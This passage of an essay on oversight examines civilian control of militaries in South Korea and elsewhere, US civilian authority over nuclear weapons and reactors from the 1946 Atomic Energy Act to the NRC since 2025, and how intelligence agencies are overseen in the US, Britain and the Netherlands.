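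The government also broke up the Defense Counterintelligence Command, which had sent troops to parliament and the election commission and organised teams to detain politicians. According to The Korea Herald's *Defense Counterintelligence Command to be dissolved in reform drive*, the June 2026 plan cut the command's 3,000 staff by about half, ended its monitoring of political trends and required regular reports to parliament. Three bodies took over its work in August. One gathers intelligence on threats, another inspects military security, and a unit of the defence ministry's investigation command handles criminal cases. The Straits Times' *South Korea’s military counter-intelligence command reform takes shape but concerns remain* notes that the investigation unit also inherited the old command's joint investigative authority under martial law.

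Splitting these powers makes it harder for one commander to both watch and arrest politicians. Critics worry that the three bodies will share information too slowly, although the ministry runs a joint council to coordinate them. Much of the new supervision depends on the defence minister, which is a greater weakness because Yoon's defence minister was a conspirator. Reports to parliament will help only if the minister cannot control what they contain.

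### Does an outside enemy make armies easier to control?

The political scientist Michael Desch explains civilian control less by laws and institutions than by the threats a country faces. In *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), he argues that civilians control an army most easily when the country faces a serious foreign threat and little danger at home. A foreign enemy tends to bring experienced civilians to power, unite the government and turn the army's attention outwards. Control is weakest when the main threat is internal, because civilians are divided, some of them seek the army's support, and officers start to see domestic politics as their business.

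Harold Lasswell, an earlier political scientist, feared that a long military crisis would create a "garrison state" in which generals gained power at civilians' expense. Desch counters that civilian control weakened in both the United States and Russia after the Cold War, when the foreign threat declined. Feaver attributes the American change to wider disagreements between civilians and officers and a lower chance that officers would be punished, so the American case fits both explanations and can't show which is right.

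Indonesia fits Desch's argument quite well, since its army spent decades fighting separatists and opponents at home. Spain fits only partly. In 1981 it faced Basque terrorism and no urgent foreign threat, which helps explain that year's coup attempt, but civilians then gained firm control of the armed forces even though the terrorism continued. NATO membership may have helped by giving officers a mission abroad, as Desch's theory suggests.

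Desch measures civilian control by whether civilians or officers prevail when they disagree. This measure does not work well for South Korea in 2024, where civilians disagreed with one another. If troops had cleared the National Assembly chamber as President Yoon ordered, he would have prevailed over his reluctant officers, and civilian control would have looked stronger by this measure.

South Korea in 1979 is a more direct problem for the theory. Few countries faced a greater foreign threat, with a large North Korean army just across the border. An assassin killed President Park in October. In December, Chun, who headed the military's security command, arrested the army chief of staff and took control of the armed forces, while his ally Roh Tae-woo brought troops from a front-line division to Seoul. Desch expects soldiers who face serious threats at home and abroad to be inclined to stay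 out of politics because a coup could expose the country to defeat, but Chun and Roh took that risk.

Desch could reply that South Korea also had serious unrest at home, and that he predicts poor civilian control when foreign and domestic threats are both high. But he also calls that combination indeterminate, so many outcomes would fit his theory. The later improvement is harder to attribute to a change in the foreign threat, because North Korea remained dangerous while Kim Young-sam broke up Hanahoe and the courts convicted Chun and Roh. The domestic threat did fall after 1987, but partly because civilians had taken political power back from the army.

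## How did the United States put nuclear technology under civilian authority?

When the Second World War ended, the United States Army owned the laboratories, factories and materials that had produced the first atomic bombs. Congress had paid for them while knowing very little about them. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 study *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the government hid the money in the budgets of several agencies, and only the four chairmen of the military and appropriations committees reviewed it. Civilians now had to decide who should own a technology that few of them understood, though they did not have to deal with disobedient generals, as civilians in Spain and Indonesia did.

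### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

The War Department drafted the first serious bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control over every form of atomic energy, and breaches of secrecy would have carried up to ten years in prison (Garisto, *December 1945*, 2021). According to a Department of Energy history, many scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the wartime atomic sites, opposed the bill because it kept research under the military and they wanted to exchange findings freely again.

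President Truman had asked Congress for a law on nuclear technology, but late in 1945 he privately withdrew his support for the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House was worried about the president's authority. The bill gave the commission's administrator broad powers and made it very hard for a president to remove the administrator or the commissioners. Even an all-civilian commission could therefore have escaped the control of elected officials.

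Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee, became its chairman and introduced a rival bill on 20 December. The Nuclear Museum reports that he at first wanted to exclude the military entirely from the new commission. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought the bill weak on security, disliked the small role it gave the military, and opposed civilian custody of the weapons.

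The Senate passed an amended bill on 1 June 1946, the House followed on 20 July by 256 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The scientists had won a civilian agency but not the openness they wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that at the last minute Congress added heavy penalties for spreading nuclear secrets.

### What the 1946 Act set up

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five full-time commissioners. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president also decided, at least once a year, how much fissile material the AEC should produce.

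The armed services had a Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult on every matter the committee thought relevant to weapons. If the committee objected to a decision, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could then take the complaint to the president, an elected civilian, whose decision was final. This gave the services a formal right of appeal, whereas Schleicher had enjoyed similar access to Hindenburg through friendship.

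The federal government took ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any that private researchers lawfully made, and paid compensation for it. Nobody else could own a plant able to produce enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Such a strict rule makes evasion easier to prove, because inspectors who find unauthorised plutonium don't need to show what its holder meant to do with it.

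### The contractor-run laboratory

The AEC owned the weapons complex, but contractors ran most of it. The University of California continued to operate the Los Alamos laboratory, as it had since 1943. General Electric took over the plutonium reactors at Hanford in 1946, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T managed the Sandia laboratory from 1949. In a contractor-run laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings, equipment and product, and sets the programme and budget. The contractor hires the scientists, organises their work and chooses the technical methods. This arrangement let the government employ people who would not have accepted civil-service pay or rules.

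The 1946 Act required contracts for producing fissile material to bar the operator from subcontracting without permission, and to make it report to the commission, submit to frequent inspection and obey the commission's safety and security rules. The government could also reduce the operator's fee or replace the operator, and most of the staff would stay when the management changed. In 2014 a drum of waste burst in an underground repository after Los Alamos had packed it badly. The government withheld about nine-tenths of the fee that the consortium running the laboratory could have earned that year, and later declined to extend its contract.

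An operator can put pressure on the government by leaving, as the chemical company DuPont did when it gave up Hanford in 1946. Its scientists can also tell Congress that a programme will not work. But both sides find it difficult to end the relationship, because the government has few other organisations that can run a weapons laboratory, and the operator has few other customers who need one. The University of California was the sole operator of Los Alamos for over sixty years, so the government's threat to replace it cannot have been very credible for most of that time.

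State ownership also gave the overseer a reason to overlook problems. The Department of Energy owned Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for weapons, and it wanted those parts. It was also the main judge of the plant's operator, Rockwell. It took another agency, the FBI, which did not depend on the plant's output, to bring a case over environmental crimes. The FBI raided the plant in 1989, and Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

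### "Fully and currently informed"

The 1946 Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. The word "currently" gave the committee much of its influence, because members insisted on hearing about pending decisions so they could change them. Most legislators learn about an agency's decisions after they have been carried out.

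Waiting periods gave the committee the power to act on this information. According to its handbook (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974), a civil nuclear agreement with another country had to be before the committee for 30 days while Congress was in session, and a defence agreement for 60. Some commercial arrangements required 45 days. During that time the committee could object or arrange for Congress to block the measure, and the AEC usually settled with it beforehand.

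The committee also had unusual advantages within Congress. It could send the same bill to both chambers, and if they disagreed, its own members negotiated the compromise. It employed about twenty staff, while most committees were limited to ten. Its members kept their other committee seats and could serve indefinitely, so they became experts. From 1963 it reviewed the AEC's whole budget. In terms of the obedience condition, its eighteen members could both detect a breach and help to punish it.

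Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, tested this by withholding information he considered confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led the committee's resistance, and Strauss declined a second term. Anderson led the opposition again in 1959, when the Senate refused to confirm Strauss as commerce secretary. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss at the AEC, had to assure the committee that he shared its view of how the agency should work before its senators would support him.

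By then the committee was doing more than oversight. Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which policies the committee set and which the AEC set. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3* calls the result "micro-mismanagement". When Senator Mike Mansfield suggested a similar committee for intelligence, a memorandum in the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* objected that control of an executive department belonged to the executive. A Senate aide quoted in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) said the atomic energy committee "wasn't really that effective", but the aide was arguing against creating a new joint committee.

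The joint committee was less useful to the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the military had and where it kept them only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. In 1974, according to a Ford Library document, he introduced a bill to ensure that the Senate received the nuclear information it needed for its decisions. Congress had delegated oversight to a small group that knew much more than other members, so it was hard for Congress to monitor the committee as well as the organisations the committee oversaw.

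### From civilian custody to coded locks

The 1946 Act let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman was reluctant to do so because he feared officers might use them too early, and the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile. Feaver's early study of weapon custody, *Guarding the guardians*, calls this policy "assertive control".

The Korean War weakened the policy. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* recounts that non-nuclear bomb components went to bases in Britain in August 1950, and that more later went to ships and other overseas bases. The fissile cores stayed in the United States, so commanders abroad had no usable bomb. On 6 April 1951, five days before he dismissed General MacArthur, Truman gave the military a small number of complete weapons to station on Guam without consulting the AEC. By September 1952 he had agreed that the Defense Department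 would have custody of all weapons overseas and any it needed at home.

Under Eisenhower, the military gained custody of nearly every nuclear weapon. One reason was that newer designs sealed the core inside the bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could no longer hold it separately. The government also worried that a transfer might take too long after a surprise attack. A 1956 agreement between the AEC and the Department of Defense allowed certain commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command, to start the transfer of weapons by declaring a defence emergency. They could do this before telling the president and the AEC's chairman, but had to report it to them immediately afterwards.

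Custody of a nuclear weapon did not include permission to use it. That permission remained with the president, but Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

The joint committee helped to restore some control. *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, by James Ramey, the committee's former executive director, describes a secret session on custody in February 1960. The story reached a New York newspaper the next morning, and Eisenhower had to discuss it publicly that day. At the end of 1960, committee members toured NATO bases and found American weapons on allied aircraft under very light guard. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Soldiers could then hold a weapon but not fire it without a code from their superiors, which solved much of the problem that civilian custody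 had been meant to solve.

### Promoting and regulating private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, although the government owned their fuel for another decade. *Atomic Energy Acts* explains that Eisenhower wanted the commission to encourage industry to develop nuclear power. The five commissioners therefore had to persuade companies to build reactors while also refusing to license unsafe reactors.

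In June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers reported that they lacked enough evidence that a fast reactor planned near Detroit could operate safely at that site. The commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. Senator Anderson protested, and in 1957 Congress made the advisers a statutory body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and required its reports on licence applications to be public. The reactor suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, without a significant release of radiation.

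The AEC nonetheless remained the main federal body responsible for reactor safety until 1975 (Walker 1997). By the early 1970s many more reactors were running, and safety groups were criticizing the commission for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC. It gave promotion and weapons work to a new research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and gave licensing and inspection to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

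The joint committee had the same conflict of interest and lasted a little longer. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The House took away its legislative powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. The duty to inform survives in the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, which requires the NRC and the energy secretary to keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed". These committees have less power over nuclear policy than the joint committee had, because several of them share the subject and because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could no longer block executive decisions by simple resolution. The joint committee's influence came from its exclusive jurisdiction and its veto at least as much as from the duty to keep it informed.

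### Inspectors who live near the plant

As an experiment, the AEC began posting inspectors permanently at reactors in June 1974. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that twenty inspectors were in place in 1978. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC expanded the programme faster, and by 1981 it had inspectors at every operating plant.

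Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and check whether managers have fixed known faults. They also attend the morning meeting where managers plan the day's work, according to a booklet on an inspector's typical day. The operator must give them the same immediate access as its own employees and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors cannot fine anyone, but they report serious problems to the NRC, which can issue penalties or order a shutdown.

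They also take complaints from plant workers, so they combine routine inspections ("police patrol" oversight) with responses to reports from others ("fire alarm" oversight). A worker who notices a skipped test can tell an official who knows the plant and can go and look.

The NRC guards against regulatory capture by moving inspectors after seven years at most, making them disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and discouraging them from attending social events with plant employees. Inspectors also inspect other sites, partly to stay objective.

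The Three Mile Island accident also led the nuclear utilities to found their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute reports the grade to the company's chief executive, and the industry's insurer takes it into account. Companies cooperate because a serious accident at one plant could close the others. But the grades are confidential, so the institute does not provide civilian oversight.

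The institute's power also depends partly on the NRC. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been asleep on duty. The institute then wrote a harsh letter to the company's directors, and the two top executives left.

Neither body caught the problem at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where leaking acid ate a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel over several years. Workers found the hole in March 2002, when only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. The NRC's resident inspectors had excellent access to the plant but had not recognised the warning signs. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown to check for cracks but let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced this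 decision.

### Success or capture?

The main evidence that civilian control succeeded is how the weapons were handled. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over an enormous military programme within a year and a half of the end of the war. Presidents then decided how many bombs to build and when officers could hold them, and the armed forces accepted those decisions. Some members of Congress also knew enough to challenge a chairman of the commission and win.

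The argument that civilian overseers were captured rests on how they used their authority. Ramey describes a dispute over suppressing information that suggested somewhat greater hazards from fallout. The federal government did not set up a compensation scheme for people living downwind of the Nevada test site until 1990. Symington was shocked by the influence in the joint committee of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

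The committee's members wanted more reactors and bombs from early on, and in the early 1950s they often pushed a more cautious AEC to expand, so "capture" is not quite the right word for most of their conduct. Rotating the members or limiting their contact with industry would have changed little, because they sincerely believed in the programme. The country needed overseers with a different purpose and access to the same secrets, and it had few of them before the 1970s.

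Civilian authority was effective at controlling the armed forces but protected the public poorly. The secrecy that strengthened the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also kept out the people most likely to disagree with it.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

President Trump ordered a "wholesale" revision of the NRC's rules on 23 May 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) notes that between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Most of those permits came from the AEC, which Congress abolished partly because it promoted the industry it regulated. Slower growth in demand and rising costs also help explain why companies stopped ordering reactors.

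The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running, and it directs the agency to cut staff, according to the State of Oklahoma's summary, *Executive Order 14300*. The NRC must also weigh safety against the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). That requirement brings back some of the conflict that the 1974 division was meant to end. Congress had also told the agency, in a 2024 law, to license reactors faster.

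In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson (Marlin, 2026, *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The law lets a president remove commissioners for the same three reasons as in 1946, but Hanson said Trump had given no cause. The remaining commissioners now have reason to think they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision.

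The agency has also lost experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most senior staff were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Less knowledgeable inspectors and reviewers will detect fewer problems, even if their legal powers stay the same.

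Three rules from the autumn of 2026 show how the order is changing the NRC's work. Since October, companies have been able to reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. Opponents fear that classified data will keep outsiders from checking the safety case, but the NRC says it will still review each application independently.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule published on 3 November sets deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months for hearings in which members of the public contest a licence. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that hearings will start soon after the NRC accepts an objection, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. Opponents may therefore have to argue their case before they know what the staff have concluded. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*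 (2026), the NRC dropped some proposals after public comments, including one that would have made opponents argue the merits of an objection before the agency decided whether to hear it.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that growing demand for power requires faster licensing and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). He has a point, because a regulator can be slow without being careful. The NRC still decides each licence itself and keeps its inspectors at the plants. But it is clearly less independent of the president than it was before 2025, and the current president wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

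The third rule, published on 17 November, narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the safety advisers whom Congress protected after the Detroit dispute. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and would lose its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflects the committee's mission. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

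## How are secret services overseen when the overseers cannot speak in public?

People who oversee an intelligence agency get almost all their information from its own files and staff, so they cannot easily check what it tells them. They may also commit a crime by repeating what they learn, which makes it hard to appeal to voters when the agency ignores them. An inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can look at a leaking valve, and anyone can read about the fine that follows.

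At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not say so. The public found out three months later because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

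### The Church Committee

Until the 1970s a few senior members of Congress oversaw the CIA informally, and some of them preferred not to know much. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the agency had spied on anti-war activists. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and chose Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, to lead the inquiry. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* records a peak staff of 150, some 800 witnesses and 110,000 documents.

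President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate, but documents often came late. The investigators knew what to ask for largely because the agencies had kept records of their own misconduct. The best known of these records was the CIA's "Family Jewels", an internal list of misdeeds going back to the Eisenhower years. The agencies would have been much harder to investigate if they had written less down.

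The committee found that the NSA had monitored telegrams to and from the United States and shared some of the contents with other agencies. The FBI had run a long programme to disrupt and discredit political groups, with Martin Luther King among its targets. The CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. The committee concluded that these abuses went back to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and that no single party or president was responsible.

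Church held most hearings in private and used a few televised ones to show the public selected cases. Ford wanted to release only a summary of the findings. The committee instead published six volumes totalling 2,702 pages in April 1976, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The CIA's short history, *A Look Back … The Church Committee Meets*, stresses the committee's conclusion that the country needed secret operations, with proper safeguards.

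The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a secret court to approve wiretaps. The CIA did not get an independent inspector general, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, until 1989. By then, the Iran-Contra affair had shown that officials could still hide operations from the permanent committees, as White House staff had done with arms sales to Iran.

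### A court that hears one side

To wiretap someone under the 1978 act, the government must normally show the court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court turned down about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials often change or withdraw weak applications, so the low number of refusals does not prove that the court was careless. But the court hears only the government, so the judges depend on what it tells them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications the court had approved for FBI wiretaps of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

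Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. The court instead reviewed the procedures for choosing targets and searching the results, and could approve them for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages.

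On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection but objected to search filters the FBI used. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the filters let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. Eight days later a government fact sheet gave the FBI's compliance rate for searches of Americans as 98.9 per cent. That rate can cover only searches the FBI records, so it may well have left out the disputed ones.

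Wyden warned other senators in April of "major compliance problems", but could not publish the ruling. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate committee asked the government to release it by 15 May. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. By late October it had done neither, and the public knew the substance only from press reports.

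Congress's strongest power over the Section 702 programme is the expiry date it puts in the law, which forces the government to ask for a renewal. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out in March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a hearing that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The government therefore has less reason to accept new limits quickly than it would if collection had stopped when the law expired.

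### Three designs compared

| | US congressional committees | Britain's dual approval | Dutch control bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", but the president can restrict some briefings to eight leaders | Judges see each warrant application, and inspectors check the records later | One body sees each request, and another can search the services' own systems |
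| **Staff** | Professional staff, whom the president can exclude from the most secret briefings | Inspectors, lawyers and a panel of technical advisers | Lawyers and technical specialists |
| **Power to stop an operation** | None directly, but Congress can cut money or change the law | A warrant does not take effect if the judge refuses it | A refusal binds the minister |
| **Right to publish** | The full Senate can vote to release secrets over the president's objection | The prime minister can remove passages from reports | Public reports, with secret matter in a closed annex |

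American committees can ask whether an operation is wise as well as whether it is legal. But members who disapprove of an operation often have nowhere to take their objections. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret NSA programme to intercept communications without warrants. He could not consult his staff or a lawyer. In a handwritten letter, he told Vice-President Dick Cheney: "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

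Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 requires two people to approve the most intrusive warrants. A minister decides whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge then reviews the decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the minister can act alone, but the judge must decide within three working days. The arrangement combines a minister who answers to Parliament with a judge whose career does not depend on the minister.

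The minister and the judge who must both approve a British interception warrant rely on the same application. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic security service, had broken the rules for storing and deleting intercepted data while assuring judges that it complied with them. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully for years and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. Requiring a second signature did not help, because neither signatory could see inside MI5's computer systems.

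The Netherlands deals with that problem more directly. Since 2018, the services have needed approval from the minister and then from a three-member board before using their most intrusive powers. One of the board's members can be a technical expert. A separate committee has access to the services' systems and investigates how they used these powers. Germany set up a similar system in 2022, after its Constitutional Court ruled that the state must respect the basic rights of foreigners it monitors abroad. Former federal judges and prosecutors approve the foreign intelligence service's surveillance in advance, and a second branch with technical staff inspects it.

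The Dutch services complained that advance approval was too slow against hackers who change servers within hours. Parliament responded with a temporary law, in force since 2024, that moved some checks on cyber operations from before they start to while they are under way. The oversight committee can order such an operation to stop, and the minister can appeal to a court. The approval board's technical member, Bert Hubert, had resigned over the plan in 2022. Overseers who check an operation while it is under way can see more of what the hackers and the services do, but the intrusion has already begun by then.

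The Dutch design is probably the best of the three for discovering whether a service obeys its surveillance rules. But its overseers have less standing than elected politicians to argue about policy, and warrants cover only some of what secret services do (the CIA did not need one to hold prisoners abroad).

### Why Congress learns slowly

The political scientist Amy Zegart looked to Congress itself for the causes of weak American intelligence oversight. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011) she compared the intelligence committees with others by number of hearings, members' length of service, control over spending and the interest groups active in their field. The intelligence committees held fewer hearings than committees on subjects such as banking and commerce. Hardly any members of Congress had worked for an intelligence agency, so most committee members had to learn the subject while serving.

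Both chambers of Congress limited members to eight years on their intelligence committees, partly to prevent capture by the agencies they oversaw. The Senate kept its limit until 2004. With steady turnover, the average member under an eight-year limit has about four years' experience.

The intelligence committees could also only recommend how much to spend. The appropriations committees provided the money, so an agency that disliked one committee's conditions could seek help from another. In 2004 the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed giving one committee the power both to authorise spending and to provide the money. Congress reorganised the agencies that year but largely kept its own division of powers.

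Zegart attributes this to incentives. Intelligence brings few jobs or contracts that a member of Congress can claim credit for at home, and few organised groups reward good oversight. A member who helps prevent a disaster in secret cannot mention it in a campaign. This theory explains well why Congress leaves known faults in place. The number of hearings is weaker evidence, because a committee can do its best work by reading documents for years, as the Senate committee did when it investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners.

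### The CIA searches its overseers' computers

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspects in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding. In 2007 the press revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to study the whole programme. Its Republican members withdrew their staff that autumn because a criminal investigation of CIA officers made it unlikely that witnesses would talk. The Democratic staff continued, using only documents.

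The CIA required committee staff to read the files in a building it had leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied, after contractors had screened every page. It agreed that staff would have a separate section of the network. In 2010 the staff noticed that some 900 documents they had been reading had disappeared, and the CIA eventually admitted removing them.

The staff also found drafts of an internal review that the CIA had prepared for its then director, Leon Panetta. According to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, the drafts agreed with some of the committee's most critical findings, which the CIA was disputing in its official response. Staff took printed copies to the Senate. In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review. The CIA's acting general counsel, who had been a lawyer for the detention programme,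 asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

Feinstein wrote privately to the CIA's director, John Brennan, and got no satisfactory answer. In March 2014 she described the search on the Senate floor. Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into the committee's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general reported that five employees had improperly accessed them, and that the criminal referral rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and a board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline.

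The CIA's search was exposed because the inspector general could examine the agency's systems and Feinstein could speak publicly about the search without revealing an intelligence secret. But no one was punished, so a CIA officer considering a similar search in future would have little to fear beyond embarrassment.

In the Congressional Record (2016), Feinstein says the Senate intelligence committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme drew on more than 6.3 million pages of cables, emails and other records. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument over what the CIA could black out. It concluded that the agency had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about the programme's brutality and results. The CIA and the committee's Republicans rejected the claim that the harsh methods had produced no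 unique intelligence. The full study, of more than 6,000 pages, remains secret. The inquiry held no one to account, but it led Congress in 2015 to restrict all government interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual.

### When the seats are empty

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was meant to give the public a better view of counter-terrorism programmes. It has five members from different parties, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. PCLOB's *History and Mission* explains that the board can read classified records and interview officials, and must publish as much of its work as it can. The board cannot stop a programme. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked a legal basis, and Congress ended it the following year.

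The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs three members for a quorum and has often lacked them. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, but the Senate confirmed its first four members only in August 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Between those dates, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *PCLOB Dormant* that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". Emails in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) show that members hurried to finish classified reports before another lapse in 2017.

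Those gaps came mainly from neglect. In January 2025 the White House asked the three Democratic members to resign. The chair was about to leave anyway, and President Trump dismissed the other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, when they refused. That left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. According to the news site The Record, the board could then no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue approved ones.

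LeBlanc and Felten's *Complaint* (2025) argued that members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not advise Congress candidly if they could lose their posts for criticising the executive. A district judge ordered the two reinstated in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order in July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges noted that the board's statute contains no limit on the president's power to dismiss members, and they did not let the board's loss of a quorum change the result.

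The Supreme Court has since made the members' case harder by striking down, in June 2026, an explicit limit on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor, Expanding Presidential Removal Power* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that the ruling will affect other agencies. LeBlanc and Felten have to show that Congress implicitly protected them from dismissal. Their lawyer told an appeals panel in November that Congress had moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026).

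Williams told a conference in February 2025 that the board was "open for business", and its staff still publish reports. A report from April 2026 praised Section 702, found that reforms had improved compliance, and warned that the FBI might be missing threats by searching for information about Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who refused to call the document a real board report. The board replied that it was following rules its members had adopted in October 2024, when they still had a quorum.

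The reply addresses the procedural complaint but not the one about independence. Williams had publicly urged Congress to renew Section 702, and no other member was there to dissent. The report also came out sixteen days after the surveillance court ruled on the FBI's filters, but that ruling was secret, so the public could not compare the two.

A later staff report was more critical. It found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to determine where the bureau put its resources, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. The staff can evidently still criticise an agency, but the board remains without a quorum. Even if the dismissed members won in court, the president would not have to nominate anyone to the vacant seats.

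## How have states overseen private companies with powers of national weight?

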